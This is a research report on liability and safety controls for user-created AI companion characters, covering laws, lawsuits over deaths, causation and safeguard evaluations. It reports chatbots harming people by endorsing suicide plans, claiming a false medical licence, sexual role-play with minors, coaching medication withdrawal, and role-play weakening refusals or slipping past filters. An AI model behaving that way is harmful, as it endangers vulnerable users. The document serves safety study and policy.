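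Under the bill, the company that provides the Ms Harrow persona would be responsible, even though someone else made the persona a strict teacher. The bill would also void contract terms that shift this liability to people in exchange for access to the service. Because creators are users of the platform, a company probably couldn't use its terms of service to make them pay for its violations.

| Law | In force | Who must comply | Who may sue |
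|---|---|---|---|
| New York, first companion law | 5 November 2025 | Companion operators | Attorney general |
| California, SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | Platform operators | Injured people |
| California, Adam's Law | 1 January 2027; most duties 1 July 2027 | Chatbot operators | Public prosecutors; harmed children or their parents |
| New York, ban on unsafe features | 1 January 2027 | Companies that provide companions | Attorney general |

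### The federal inquiry and bills in Congress

In September 2025, the FTC ordered Alphabet, Meta, Instagram, OpenAI, Snap, xAI and the owner of Character.AI to explain how they test chatbots and limit harm to children. It also asked how they "develop and approve characters" and make money from engagement. Chai did not receive an order. The orders did not accuse anyone of wrongdoing, because the FTC issued them under its power to conduct studies without a specific law-enforcement purpose.

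The Commission does not appear to have published any findings from the study. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, told senators in April 2026 that the agency must not become a general AI regulator (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). An investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies became public that September, but Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026) does not describe it as a result of the study.

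The Commission's files could still help families in court, because records of what companies told the agency might show that the companies could have foreseen the harm. Six days after the order on the Garcia settlement, a lawyer at a firm that had represented Garcia requested the agency's internal records on risks to children, according to Law Street Media's *A New Wave of Litigation Over AI Chatbots*.

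The GUARD Act, the bill in Congress closest to an outright ban, would prohibit companies from offering AI companions to anyone under 18. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on 30 April 2026, according to Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026). Companies would have to verify users' ages and stop chatbots from posing as therapists, doctors or other licensed professionals. Criminal fines could reach $250,000 per offence. An earlier draft would have made it a crime merely to offer a chatbot that posed a risk of sexual conversations with minors, but senators narrowed that provision. *Warner Applauds Committee Passage of Bill Protecting Children from AI*, a summary from one of the bill's sponsors in Hampton Roads Messenger, lists crimes and duties for companies but none for the users who create personas.

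Other senators have proposed rules short of a ban. A bill from Andy Kim and Jon Husted would require parental safeguards and prohibit romantic interactions with children, according to News 12's *Sens. Kim, Husted introduce bipartisan bill to regulate AI companion chatbots* (2026). PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children's Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026) reports that the House passed a broader child-safety package on 29 June. A Senate committee advanced four rival proposals in August, and several senators called the House version "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*.

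None of these bills appears to have become law by the start of December. Any that have not passed when the new Congress begins in January will lapse and need to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) suggests that the states may still move faster.

### Is a character user content?

Section 230, a federal law from 1996, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Anyone responsible even "in part" for creating the information counts as a provider of it. The protection therefore depends on who created the words at issue, and a conversation with a user-created character mixes words from several sources.

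The creator's greeting and description are the easiest parts to classify as user content, because a member of the public wrote them and the platform displays them much as it would a social-media post. A platform could argue that the model's replies are user content too, because the model only carries out the creator's instructions and responds to the user's prompts. That argument is strongest when the creator asked for exactly the behaviour that caused the harm, as Anderley's creator did.

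Plaintiffs answer that the company's model composes the replies. For instance, neither the creator nor the user chose Emilie's false licence number. Character.AI also credits the greeting to the persona's creator, which implies that the creator did not write the later messages. Kentucky makes this argument in its suit.

In *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), a federal appeals court asked whether a website had materially contributed to what made the content unlawful, a test that could separate these contributions. Under that test, Character.AI would probably be protected for Emilie's job title but not for her licence number. The test is harder to apply to Anderley, because the creator requested the abuse and the model wrote it. The words "in part" suggest that the company and the creator could both be responsible for such replies.

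The Garcia ruling did not settle whether Section 230 covers AI-generated text, because the defendants' motion relied on free speech and other defences. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested in a 2023 Supreme Court hearing that such text might fall outside Section 230, but his remark was not binding. The law's original sponsors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it was not meant to cover generative AI. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, who later introduced the GUARD Act, proposed a bill in 2023 to write that exclusion into the statute, but Congress did not pass it.

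Plaintiffs can avoid part of the dispute over Section 230 by suing over the product's design. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not block a claim over Snapchat's speed filter, because the claim concerned Snap's own design. Plaintiffs could use the same reasoning in a suit over missing age checks, regardless of who wrote the character.

### Britain and Australia

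Britain's Online Safety Act regulates services on which users share content with each other. In an open letter in November 2024, the regulator Ofcom explained that this includes services where people create chatbots for others to use. Ofcom treats what those chatbots generate as user-generated content, so the platform must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content and material harmful to children, even though a user created the character.

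Australia regulates chatbots through industry codes that eSafety registered in September 2025. Since March 2026, the codes have required companion services to keep children from sexual and self-harm material, using age checks where the risk is high. Chai limited its Australian service to paying subscribers the same month. A subscription can help keep children out, but a payment card does not prove the user's age.

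### Objections to the laws

Age checks can require adults to hand over identity documents before they discuss private matters with a chatbot. The Software and Information Industry Association raised this objection to the GUARD Act, and Senator Alex Padilla voted for the bill despite similar concerns. The states have tried to limit this loss of privacy. New York's bill requires companies to offer at least one method that doesn't depend on a government ID or that keeps the user anonymous to the company, and to delete the data after the check. California has a system in which phones and app stores pass an age bracket to apps, so the chatbot company doesn't need to see a document.

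The free-speech objection is strongest against New York's ban on features such as personal opinions, because the ban restricts what a chatbot may express. A rule about usage time or age checks would be easier to defend. The Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors in 2011, partly because children also have a right to receive ideas. Conway's refusal to treat Character.AI's replies as speech was provisional, and a higher court could disagree. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum said that several of the New York law's categories are broad or undefined (Associated Press, *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids*, 2026).

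Bans can also remove things that teenagers value, such as comfort after a break-up or help in working out who they are. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues for parental controls and targeted safeguards rather than bans, and warns that nearly 100 state bills could produce conflicting rules. Small companies would find such rules hardest to follow. During the debate on Adam's Law, start-ups complained of disproportionate costs, according to a California State Assembly analysis. But a children's advocacy group told legislators that a parallel bill did not go far enough, according to another Assembly analysis.

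Restrictions on memory could make a chatbot less safe. New York's bill prohibits features that use information about a minor's mental health from a previous session or from more than twelve hours earlier. This would make it harder for a character to build an intimate relationship with the minor, as intended, but it might also prevent the system from connecting a child's suicidal messages on Monday with an ambiguous farewell on Thursday. The attorney general can write regulations under the law, which could allow a separate safety system to remember warning signs that the character may not use.

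## Which layer caused the harm

To decide whether a character caused a death, a court has to compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. Lawyers call this the "but-for" test. For a user-created character, it leads to three questions:

1. Would the same model have given the harmful replies without the character?
2. Would the same character have given them on another model?
3. Would the harm have followed without the product's features, such as long sessions, memory, notifications and the lack of an age check?

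Even if experts had proved that the model would never have written the Daenerys chatbot's last message without the persona, a jury would still have had to decide whether Sewell Setzer would have lived if he had not received that message.

### Why chat logs are not enough

To measure a character's effect, researchers need the exact version of the model, the company's instructions and the user's messages. They then run the conversation repeatedly with and without the character's text, because a model's replies are partly random and a chat log records only one run. If the character doubled the chance of a dangerous reply from 5% to 10%, researchers would need about 430 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

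Another problem is that Sewell wrote his messages to Daenerys, so many of them would make no sense to a model without a character. If researchers kept the logged conversation and removed the character's definition just before the last reply, the model could still imitate the character's earlier messages, which would make the definition look less important than it was. If a program played Sewell's part from the start instead, the result would depend on how well it imitated him.

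Testing a character on another model requires the character's full text, which most platforms hide. Chub AI's downloadable character cards would make this test easy, but none of the deaths involved one of these cards.

Evidence about product features is found outside the chat, in records of notifications, filter alerts and registered ages. The best evidence would come from switching a feature off for randomly chosen users, as Chai and Meta have done with changes to their models to measure engagement. Sewell's parents took away his phone, and the mother in the New York case cut off her daughter's access to the app, but what happened next is a poor substitute for an experiment, because taking a character away from a child who is already attached to it is very different from the child never having met it.

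### The cases compared

In this table, "yes" means the harm would still have happened. The harm is the death in cases where someone died, and the harmful reply or the imitation in the other cases. Answers marked "probably" are inferences.

| Case | Same model, no character | Same character, another model | Without the product's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belgian man, Eliza (Chai) | Not known | Not known | Not known |
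| Sewell Setzer, Daenerys (Character.AI) | Not known | Not known | Not known; a working age limit would have prevented the chats |
| Juliana Peralta, Hero (Character.AI) | Not known | Not known | Not known; a working age limit would have prevented the chats |
| Thongbue Wongbandue, Big sis Billie (Meta) | Not known | Not known | Not known; an age limit would not have helped |
| Imitation of Jennifer Ann Crecente (Character.AI) | No | Yes | Yes, as long as the character was public |
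| Emilie's false medical licence (Character.AI) | Probably not | Probably; therapy characters on Meta's service made similar claims | Yes; one conversation was enough |
| Anderley's sexual conversation with a supposed 15-year-old (Character.AI) | Not known | Not known | Probably not, if a working age limit had kept children out |
| Sexual role-play with accounts registered to 13-year-olds (Meta AI) | Yes; no user had written a character | Does not apply | No, if Meta had admitted only adults |
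| Custom GPTs that broke OpenAI's rules | Yes, in 348 of 382 failures | Not known | Yes; five direct requests were enough |
| Adam Raine (ChatGPT) | No user-made character was involved | Does not apply | Not known |

The responsible layer is hardest to identify in the cases that involved deaths, because nobody outside the companies could repeat the conversations. The case against a creator is clearest for the imitation of Jennifer Ann, because the use of her name and photograph hurt her family regardless of what the model wrote.

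The effect of removing the character has been measured only for custom GPTs. Plain ChatGPT also broke the rules on 91% of the request sets that had led a custom GPT to break them. But most of those violations were things like writing a student's essay, so the percentage may not apply to a suicidal teenager's conversation with a character.

### Three characters and eight chatbots

MIRROR-Eval, the test with simulated suicidal users, appears to offer a quick way to tell which layer caused the harm. Its three Character.AI characters ran on the same model, and their rates of high-intensity harm ranged from 85.0% for the Friend to 92.5% for the Therapist. Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rate of the eight chatbots, at 10.0%.

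Between characters: 92.5 − 85.0 = 7.5 percentage points

Between systems: 92.5 − 10.0 = 82.5 percentage points

The gap between systems is 11 times as large as the gap between characters, but the published results don't establish how much harm the characters added, because the test had no run without a character. If Character.AI's model alone would have caused high-intensity harm in 85% of conversations, the characters added at most 7.5 points. If the model alone would have done so in 20%, every character added at least 65 points, and the three would still differ by only 7.5.

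The larger gap is also hard to interpret, because the Therapist and Claude differ in character, model, instructions and filters. Grok and Claude are easier to compare because the team used both in their default modes, with no user-written character, and they were still 72.5 points apart. The companies' own choices can therefore make a large difference even when no creator is involved.

Scores near 100% leave little room for characters to differ, but the number of red flags isn't capped in this way. Adding up the types of red flag that Liao and colleagues report gives an average of 17.3 per conversation for the Bully, 15.9 for the Friend and 15.0 for the Therapist, compared with 1.4 for Claude. The gap between systems is therefore about seven times the gap between characters. The Therapist looked worst of the three characters by percentage but had the fewest red flags per conversation.

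Three characters are also too few to represent a catalogue of 18 million. In the much larger test by Wei and colleagues, villains and humble characters differed by at least 25 percentage points after adjusting for platform, while the safest and least safe platforms differed by 41 points. By this comparison, the platform matters more than the character, but less than twice as much.

Both ratios depend on which extremes the researchers happened to include, so neither is a general measure of how much the persona matters compared with the platform. The tests also covered different situations. Wei and colleagues sent requests for help with crimes and other misconduct, which a villain character can answer while staying in role. Few characters have any instructions for responding to a suicidal user, so the model's default behavior may matter more in that case.

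Some traits change both the character and the product. The adult label, for example, describes the character but also changes what the platform allows. Characters that could produce adult content were less safe overall on every platform that separated them from the rest, although the difference was statistically significant on only five.

### The lawsuits over ChatGPT

The lawsuits over ordinary ChatGPT offer a comparison because they involve no user-made character. Adam Raine, the 16-year-old after whom California named its 2026 law, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matt and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. They allege that ChatGPT isolated Adam from his relatives and encouraged his self-destructive thoughts, according to Kazinform's *California parents file lawsuit against OpenAI following son’s death*. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI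 Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) lists their claims as wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. The Raines also allege that OpenAI blocked requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use that technology in conversations about self-harm.

OpenAI said on the day of the suit that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. It admitted that its filters had missed some content, usually because they rated it as less serious than it was. In court, OpenAI denied causing Adam's death. It attributed the harm at least partly to his "misuse" and "unforeseeable use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*.

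No court has decided who is right. On 3 February 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court grouped the Raines' case with 11 others and paused them all until a new judge took over (*Order re*, 2026). OpenAI supported the grouping and the Raines opposed it. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). No trial date had appeared by early December.

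Families have also reported this kind of harm from a chatbot without a user-made character. Lawyers for seven other plaintiffs blamed ChatGPT's memory, human-like manner, tendency to agree with users, pressure on them to keep talking and constant availability. They did so in a memorandum to California's Judicial Council supporting a request to group the lawsuits, which the San Francisco Superior Court later granted. Megan Garcia made several of the same complaints about Character.AI, but some of the similarity comes from the lawyers, since the two organisations that wrote the memorandum had also represented her.

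Daenerys may still have made a difference to Sewell, despite the comparison with ChatGPT. ChatGPT is a different model with different users, and OpenAI gives it its own manner, so it is not equivalent to Character.AI without a persona.

Counting lawsuits doesn't help to rank the two products either, because the result depends on which users are included. Character.AI settled with five families and had about 20 million monthly users, or one suit for every 4 million. The 12 grouped suits against OpenAI amount to one for every 58 million of the 700 million weekly users it claimed in August 2025. By these figures, Character.AI's rate is about 15 times as high. With American users only, the rates are almost the same, at one suit per 4.2 million Character.AI accounts and one per 5.6 million weekly ChatGPT users.

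Two later cases bear on how much of the harm one model explains. The grouped suits concern GPT-4o, according to Tech Justice Law's *Case Update*. The parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old with epilepsy who died in February 2026, have also sued over GPT-4o. They allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication and urged her to hide it from her doctors. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February.

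The alleged failures may have continued after that, which would mean GPT-4o was not the whole problem. The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, say that on 30 March he asked ChatGPT about ending his life, and that he died 23 days later. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT never alerted them and had presented suicide in a harmful way. If their account is accurate, at least some of his conversations were probably with a newer model.

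State governments have also blamed the product. *How State AG Suits Target AI Design With Consumer Laws* (Taylor, Friedman and Matelis, 2026) reports that eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while its design put children and other vulnerable users at risk. Their complaints are hardly independent. The states share the same lawyers, and *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found long identical passages in the complaints. In suits over a shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that ChatGPT is not a product and that the company is not liable for a user's crime (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

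### Harm that needs several causes at once

Suppose a creator writes a character with the greeting "I'm always on your side." One user complains about a flatmate, and an agreeable model tells him he is right. Another user says his family would be better off without him, and the same model agrees. A more cautious model with the same greeting would have contradicted him. The greeting is dangerous only when the model is agreeable and the user is vulnerable.

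When causes interact like this, nobody can divide the harm into shares. Suppose dangerous replies occur in 100 of every 1,000 conversations when the greeting, the agreeable model and the vulnerable user are all present, and in 1 of every 1,000 when any of them is missing. Changing the greeting, changing the model or helping the user beforehand would each prevent dangerous replies in 99 of those 100 conversations. Each cause then seems to account for 99% of the harm, and the total comes to 297% because the same 99 conversations are counted three times.

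MIRROR-Eval contains a real example. The table gives the average number of red flags per conversation when the simulated user had a suicide plan.

| Simulated user | Character.AI characters and Replika | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Woman aged 26 | 8.9 | 4.2 |
| Widow aged 68 | 29.2 | 7.7 |
| Difference | 20.3 | 3.5 |

Replacing the young woman with the widow added almost six times as many red flags on the companion apps as in the other column. If the user and the product had separate effects, the two increases would have been about the same. Part of the difference may be feedback, because a chatbot that approves of a plan gives the simulated user a reason to say more about it.

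Harm on Replika, which has no public catalogue of user-made characters, also depended on the user. Juneja and Lomidze found that curiosity and caring were the main emotions in about 60% of its replies, while disapproval was almost absent. This warmth without disapproval was harmless in replies about anxiety, but 56.2% of replies were harmful when a user with post-traumatic stress talked about drinking or drugs, and 31.2% were harmful when a user from the misogynistic "incel" community described violent fantasies.

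Suicide also tends to have several causes outside the chat. Research by Singapore's Institute of Mental Health, which Liao and colleagues drew on for their simulated users, found that suicide rarely has a single cause. The risk factors they used include mental and physical illness, broken relationships, unemployment, alcohol and isolation. The Belgian man's distress began long before he started talking to Eliza, and Sewell had seen a therapist and lost access to his phone.

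Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025. His estate alleges that ChatGPT fed his delusions, and its law firm, Hagens Berman, argues that the chatbot's memory and constant agreement worsened an existing mental-health crisis. The complaint also mentions a divorce and alcohol abuse. OpenAI asked the court to end the case because his mother's estate was already suing, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused in April 2026. He reasoned that whether ChatGPT caused her death was not necessarily the same question as whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*.

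Mathias Habib's parents say he had no history of mental illness and, for nearly three years, used ChatGPT only occasionally. They say the police named his philosophical discussions with it as a contributing factor in his death. If they are right, a chatbot may contribute to a death even when the user has no obvious vulnerability or long habit of frequent use. The word "contributing" leaves room for other causes, but a death with several causes might still not have happened without the chatbot.

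### Creators, model developers and platforms

Creators are most to blame when they ask for harmful behavior. Whoever wrote Anderley's profile requested an abuser, and the character behaved like one. A creator's text can also change how the same model treats a suicidal user. In MIRROR-Eval, the Bully shamed users far more often than the Friend did. The case for blaming the creator is much weaker for a character such as Hero, because someone who writes a kind friend has little reason to expect it to fail a suicidal child and cannot read the conversation when it does.

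The case against model developers rests on harm that occurs when no creator is involved. When MIRROR-Eval's simulated users went from suicidal thoughts to a plan, GPT-5.5's rate of high-intensity harm fell from 23.3% to 10.0%, while Grok's rose from 65.0% to 100%. Safer behaviour was therefore possible with mid-2026 technology. On a character platform, the model also writes nearly everything a character says when its description is only two lines long.

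Several companies may have developed a model in turn. Chai's founder said Chai's own work, not EleutherAI's, had made the chatbots emotional and engaging. Meta built AI Studio on its Llama models, and when Wei and colleagues tested two plain Llama models, each gave unsafe answers to fewer than a quarter of the questions. A developer that releases a general model is less responsible for the harm than the company that trains it to flirt, stay in role or keep people talking.

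That company is often the platform, so the case against platforms is the broadest. Platforms choose the model, admit the users, recommend the characters and hold the conversations. Character.AI emailed an account registered to a 14-year-old, inviting the user back to a creator's character based on a school shooting, and Meta approved and recommended a sexualised child character that a creator had written. The Raines and the Wans make a similar point in their complaints about copyright, since a company that can enforce a strict limit on one subject could probably enforce one on another.

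No published experiment has removed a feature such as memory or notifications and measured the effect on serious harm, which weakens this case. A child turned away by Character.AI might also have found another chatbot. The evidence that platforms could have prevented many of these conversations is therefore stronger than the evidence that any particular feature caused a death.

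## Which controls make user customisation safer

A platform can let creators choose a character's name, personality and plot while keeping a few rules fixed, such as how the character responds to a child or a suicidal user. These rules protect people only if the model still follows them after the creator has written the rest of its instructions.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic keep fixed

OpenAI's published Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* set out an order of authority that has applied since September 2025: root, system, developer, user and guideline. Root rules come from the Model Spec, and nobody can override them. A company that builds a character on an OpenAI model counts as a developer.

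A root rule added in October 2025 discourages replies that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the assistant, even if they see it as a companion. The same update extended the guidance on self-harm to delusions and mania. The model should acknowledge a distressed person's feelings without reinforcing false beliefs, whereas Eliza almost never contradicted the Belgian man.

Since December 2025, OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* has set stricter rules for users aged 13 to 17. The model should refuse to take part in self-harm, sexualised or violent immersive role-play, or attempts to conceal harm. When a risk appears credible, it should encourage the teenager to involve a parent or another trusted adult. It should also take extra care with subjects such as body image and disordered eating.

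Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets similar limits. A business may give Claude another name and personality, but may not use that persona to make it abandon its principles. Whatever the business's instructions, Claude should direct users to emergency services when a life is at risk, and should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. Users can tell it to stop suggesting professional help, but only if they show no signs of risk. If a user appears to be a minor, Claude should adjust its replies, but it should not guess a user's age from weak evidence.

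Both companies rely heavily on the model to judge whether a question is sincere or a risk is credible. Their rules cover only their own models, so a platform that runs other models can ignore them.

### Do models follow the rules?

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) acknowledges that the company's released models do not yet fully reflect it. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, measured the gap with 596 short conversations that covered every text-related section. In one conversation, a developer had created "HaikuBot", which always had to reply with a single haiku. A user asked for three, and the model passed only if it wrote a single haiku.

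GPT-4o complied in 72% of the 596 conversations, GPT-5 Thinking in 89% and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87%, which means GPT-5.4 Thinking failed in about 77. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the scoring gives a broken haiku rule the same weight as a mishandled crisis. An OpenAI model did the grading, and the conversations were simple, with nobody trying to trick the model.

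*CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from MIRROR-Eval, put models under more pressure. The team generated 1,300 settings, each with a simulated user, a companion character suited to that user, and a scenario that tested for one harmful behaviour. Ten models played the same characters, so the study comes close to the missing experiment of running one character on several models. Each model received the character's name, description and personality, but no hint of which behaviour was being tested.

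| Model playing the character | Unsafe conversations, one reply | Unsafe conversations, seven replies |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.2% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.5% | 8.1% |
| MiMo V2.6 Pro | 2.7% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.0% | 39.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.9% | 49.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 23.0% | 57.9% |
| Average of all ten models | 9.8% | 28.1% |

The best models kept their limits across a wide range of characters, which is good evidence that a platform can hold some behaviour constant while letting users customise the persona. But GPT-4o wrote these characters to meet the simulated users' needs. They were not villains or abusers from a public catalogue, so the result applies more to ordinary creators than to hostile ones.

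Seven replies give a model seven chances to fail, so the rise from 9.8% to 28.1% does not show that models become less safe as a conversation continues. If each reply had an independent 9.8% chance of being unsafe, about 51% of the longer conversations (1 − 0.902⁷) would contain a failure. The actual figure is lower, probably because some models and settings fail much more readily than others. The rates also depend on which model plays the user. In a smaller trial, the overall rate ranged from 5.1% to 18.7% across the models tried in that role, and the team chose the one that provoked the most failures.

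### Training a model to keep its limits in role

Role-play fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals, but a platform can change the training to limit the damage. Zhao and colleagues did this by giving each training example two scores:

role score = log(probability of the reply with the role's profile ÷ its probability in the original model)

unsafe score = log(probability of the reply with the profile and unsafe instructions ÷ its probability in the original model)

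Suppose one example has Ms Harrow telling a pupil to sit down. Her profile makes that line much more likely, and unsafe instructions would add little. If she mocks the pupil's weight instead, the unsafe instructions may raise the line's probability more than the profile does, in which case the method treats the example as risky. It still trains the model on the role, but penalises it for moving away from its original behaviour on the risky examples.

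The researchers tested the method with ten roles and three sets of harmful requests. These are the average shares that the models refused:

| Model | Before role-play training | After ordinary training | After the modified training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.1% | 73.0% | 87.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 81.3% | 92.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 98.1% | 91.4% | 95.2% |

The modified method recovered more than half of the lost refusals on each model. It did not lower Llama's role-play score, which was 26.9, compared with 26.6 after ordinary training. But that score measures how closely replies match reference texts, not whether people enjoy the character.

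Even with this protection, Llama answered about 13% of the harmful requests, and it refused 62.5% of deliberate attempts to bypass its safety training, down from 78.8%.

### Reviewing characters before publication

Fixed training applies to every character, whereas a review at creation looks for the ones most likely to cause trouble. Wei and colleagues trained a classifier to do this from traits such as a character's job, personality, popularity and relationship to the user. They called a character "unsafer" if its rate of unsafe answers was at least one standard deviation above average, and "safer" if its rate was below average. The best version had an F1 score of 0.81, where

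F1 = 2 × caught ÷ (2 × caught + false alarms + misses)

The researchers do not report the counts behind their score of 0.81, on a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1. As an invented illustration, among 1,000 characters whose rates follow a bell curve, about 160 would be "unsafer", 500 "safer" and 340 in between.

| Characters | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 160 "unsafer" | 130 | 30 misses |
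| 500 "safer" | 30 false alarms | 470 |

Here F1 is 260 ÷ (260 + 30 + 30), or 0.81. A classifier with 150 catches, 60 false alarms and 10 misses would get the same score, despite raising twice as many false alarms and missing a third as many unsafe characters.

Real use would be harder than the test, which excluded the middle group. The researchers left those characters out because they considered either label acceptable, but a platform would still have to deal with the flags. If the classifier flagged 30% of the middle group, it would add 102 flags, and only half of all flagged characters would be in the "unsafer" group. At that rate, a platform with 200,000 new characters a day would have about 52,000 flags a day.

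No team of moderators could review that many flagged characters, so the score is better suited to automatic measures. Wei and colleagues suggest specific warnings, search filters and feedback to creators while they write. A platform could also send test messages to each flagged character before publishing it, since similar tests of custom GPTs cost about a cent each.

The classifier's biggest weakness is that its labels came from answers to dangerous questions, on which friendly and humble characters did relatively well. So it would probably pass a kind character such as Hero, and might pass the Friend that endorsed suicide plans in MIRROR-Eval. It was also weak on some subjects, with a best score of 0.59 for adult content.

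### Filtering replies

A filter on replies can catch what the review at creation misses, because it checks the conversation itself. Existing filters work fairly well on requests for dangerous help. Wei and colleagues tested three filters against human labels on 500 answers. One, Qwen3Guard, caught 94.9% of the unsafe answers, and 18.2% of the answers it flagged were safe.

The same filter failed on companion conversations. In the CompanionSafe test, it judged 857 conversations, 528 of which ended in an unsafe reply. It classified 54.6% correctly, less than the 61.6% it would have scored by calling every conversation unsafe. When given the study's own list of harms, it detected no cases of control, manipulation or disregard for the user's feelings.

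Liao and colleagues built a specialised filter, CompanionGuard, from the failures in their own test. From each failed conversation, they used the text up to and including the first harmful reply as an unsafe example, and the text up to the previous reply as a safe one. Training an existing 8-billion-parameter filter on 16,846 such examples took about half an hour on eight processors, so a platform could feasibly do the same.

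CompanionGuard was right 73.5% of the time and had an F1 score of 0.77 for separating safe from unsafe. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 scored slightly higher on that F1 measure without special training, but CompanionGuard was better at identifying the type of harm. It also had an advantage, since its training and test examples came from the same source. The team then tried it on CompanionHarm, a separate collection of real companion conversations. The published scores imply these counts:

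| Test | Harmful conversations caught | Safe conversations wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| CompanionSafe's own test | 390 of 528 (74%) | 89 of 329 (27%) |
| CompanionHarm, real conversations | 133 of 420 (32%) | 81 of 971 (8%) |

Suppose a platform applied the filter to 10,000 conversations, of which 100 were harmful. At the rates for real conversations, it would catch 32 of the harmful ones, miss 68 and wrongly flag about 830 of the 9,900 harmless ones. Users would soon hate the filter if each flag blocked the chat.

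False alarms do less harm when the response to a flag is milder. In 2023, Chai already generated four candidate replies to each message. A platform with that design could replace a flagged reply with another, and the user would not notice if the flag was wrong. But repeated flags should have stronger consequences. Character.AI's filter flagged a sexual scene with a supposed 13-year-old eight times, and the scene continued after each notice.

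### Crises, age checks and time limits

When a user may be suicidal, the chatbot needs to drop the character, say plainly that it is an AI, and direct the person to help. Replacing a single reply is not enough. The general-purpose models in MIRROR-Eval nearly always referred users with a suicide plan to a crisis service, but they were not playing a user-created character, so the result does not show how often a model would drop one.

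Breaking character also has drawbacks. Some teenagers write sad stories to make themselves cry, and they would learn to ignore a helpline message that appeared in every sad scene. The chatbot could instead step out of the story briefly and ask whether the user is talking about themselves. This would delay a novelist by a few seconds, but it would not help users who hide their distress, so the platform would also need to consider earlier messages.

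Age checks determine who gets the stricter rules. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a separate version for people who say they are 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. Moving users of uncertain age to a safer version is less drastic than barring them from open-ended chat, as Character.AI did, because an adult mistaken for a teenager can still use the assistant with some restrictions. The software can also mistake a teenager for an adult, so the rules for suicidal users must apply in the adult version too.

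Time limits do little to prevent the earliest failures. Among the seven-reply conversations that became unsafe in CompanionSafe, 16% did so at the first reply and the rest by the seventh. Someone who sends a message a minute would receive all seven replies well before reaching the one-hour limit that California will apply to children. A limit could still reduce lost sleep and the long private exchanges in which attachment grows. But cutting off a child during a crisis could do harm, so the timer should connect the child to some form of help.

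### Villains, adult choices and other platforms

Strict filters can ruin fiction. CompanionSafe's list of harms includes simulated violence and a companion's declaration of love for someone other than the user. A filter that applied this list literally could block a duel in a fantasy story or a plot about an affair. GPT-5.6 Luna, the safest model overall, failed 27% of the tests on infidelity, which may upset a user but is far less serious than encouraging suicide.

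A rule about effects outside the story would leave more room for fiction, because a villain can threaten the hero without giving the user workable advice on fraud. A safe answer also does not have to be a refusal. In tests by Wei and colleagues, refusals made up less than 10% of the safe answers from two Llama models.

Adults may want cruelty, horror or sex in their stories, and fixed rules about crises, children and sincere questions need not prevent this. It is harder to stop permission for such content from affecting a model's other answers. Characters allowed to produce adult content also gave less safe answers on other subjects, so an adult who chooses an explicit romance may get worse advice about crime without asking for it.

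Users who dislike a platform's limits can leave, and reporters have found banned users looking for looser services. Wei and colleagues list 102.8 million monthly visits for JanitorAI and 34.4 million for SpicyChat, two popular alternatives that allow adult characters. Controls on one platform therefore protect some users and lead others to move elsewhere. They are still worthwhile for a child who opens a popular app and would never have searched for a looser one, but blocking harmless stories drives users away for no benefit.

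Some people can do without a platform by downloading an open-weight model, whose developer has released its trained parameters, and running it at home with a character card and a program such as SillyTavern. No company then checks their age, reviews the character or filters the replies. The only safeguard left is the model's own training, which varies greatly. Among open-weight models, MiMo V2.6 Pro was unsafe in 9.9% of CompanionSafe's seven-reply conversations and Qwen3-32B in 57.9%. Developers can therefore give home users some protection, but anyone with the skill to fine-tune the model can weaken it.
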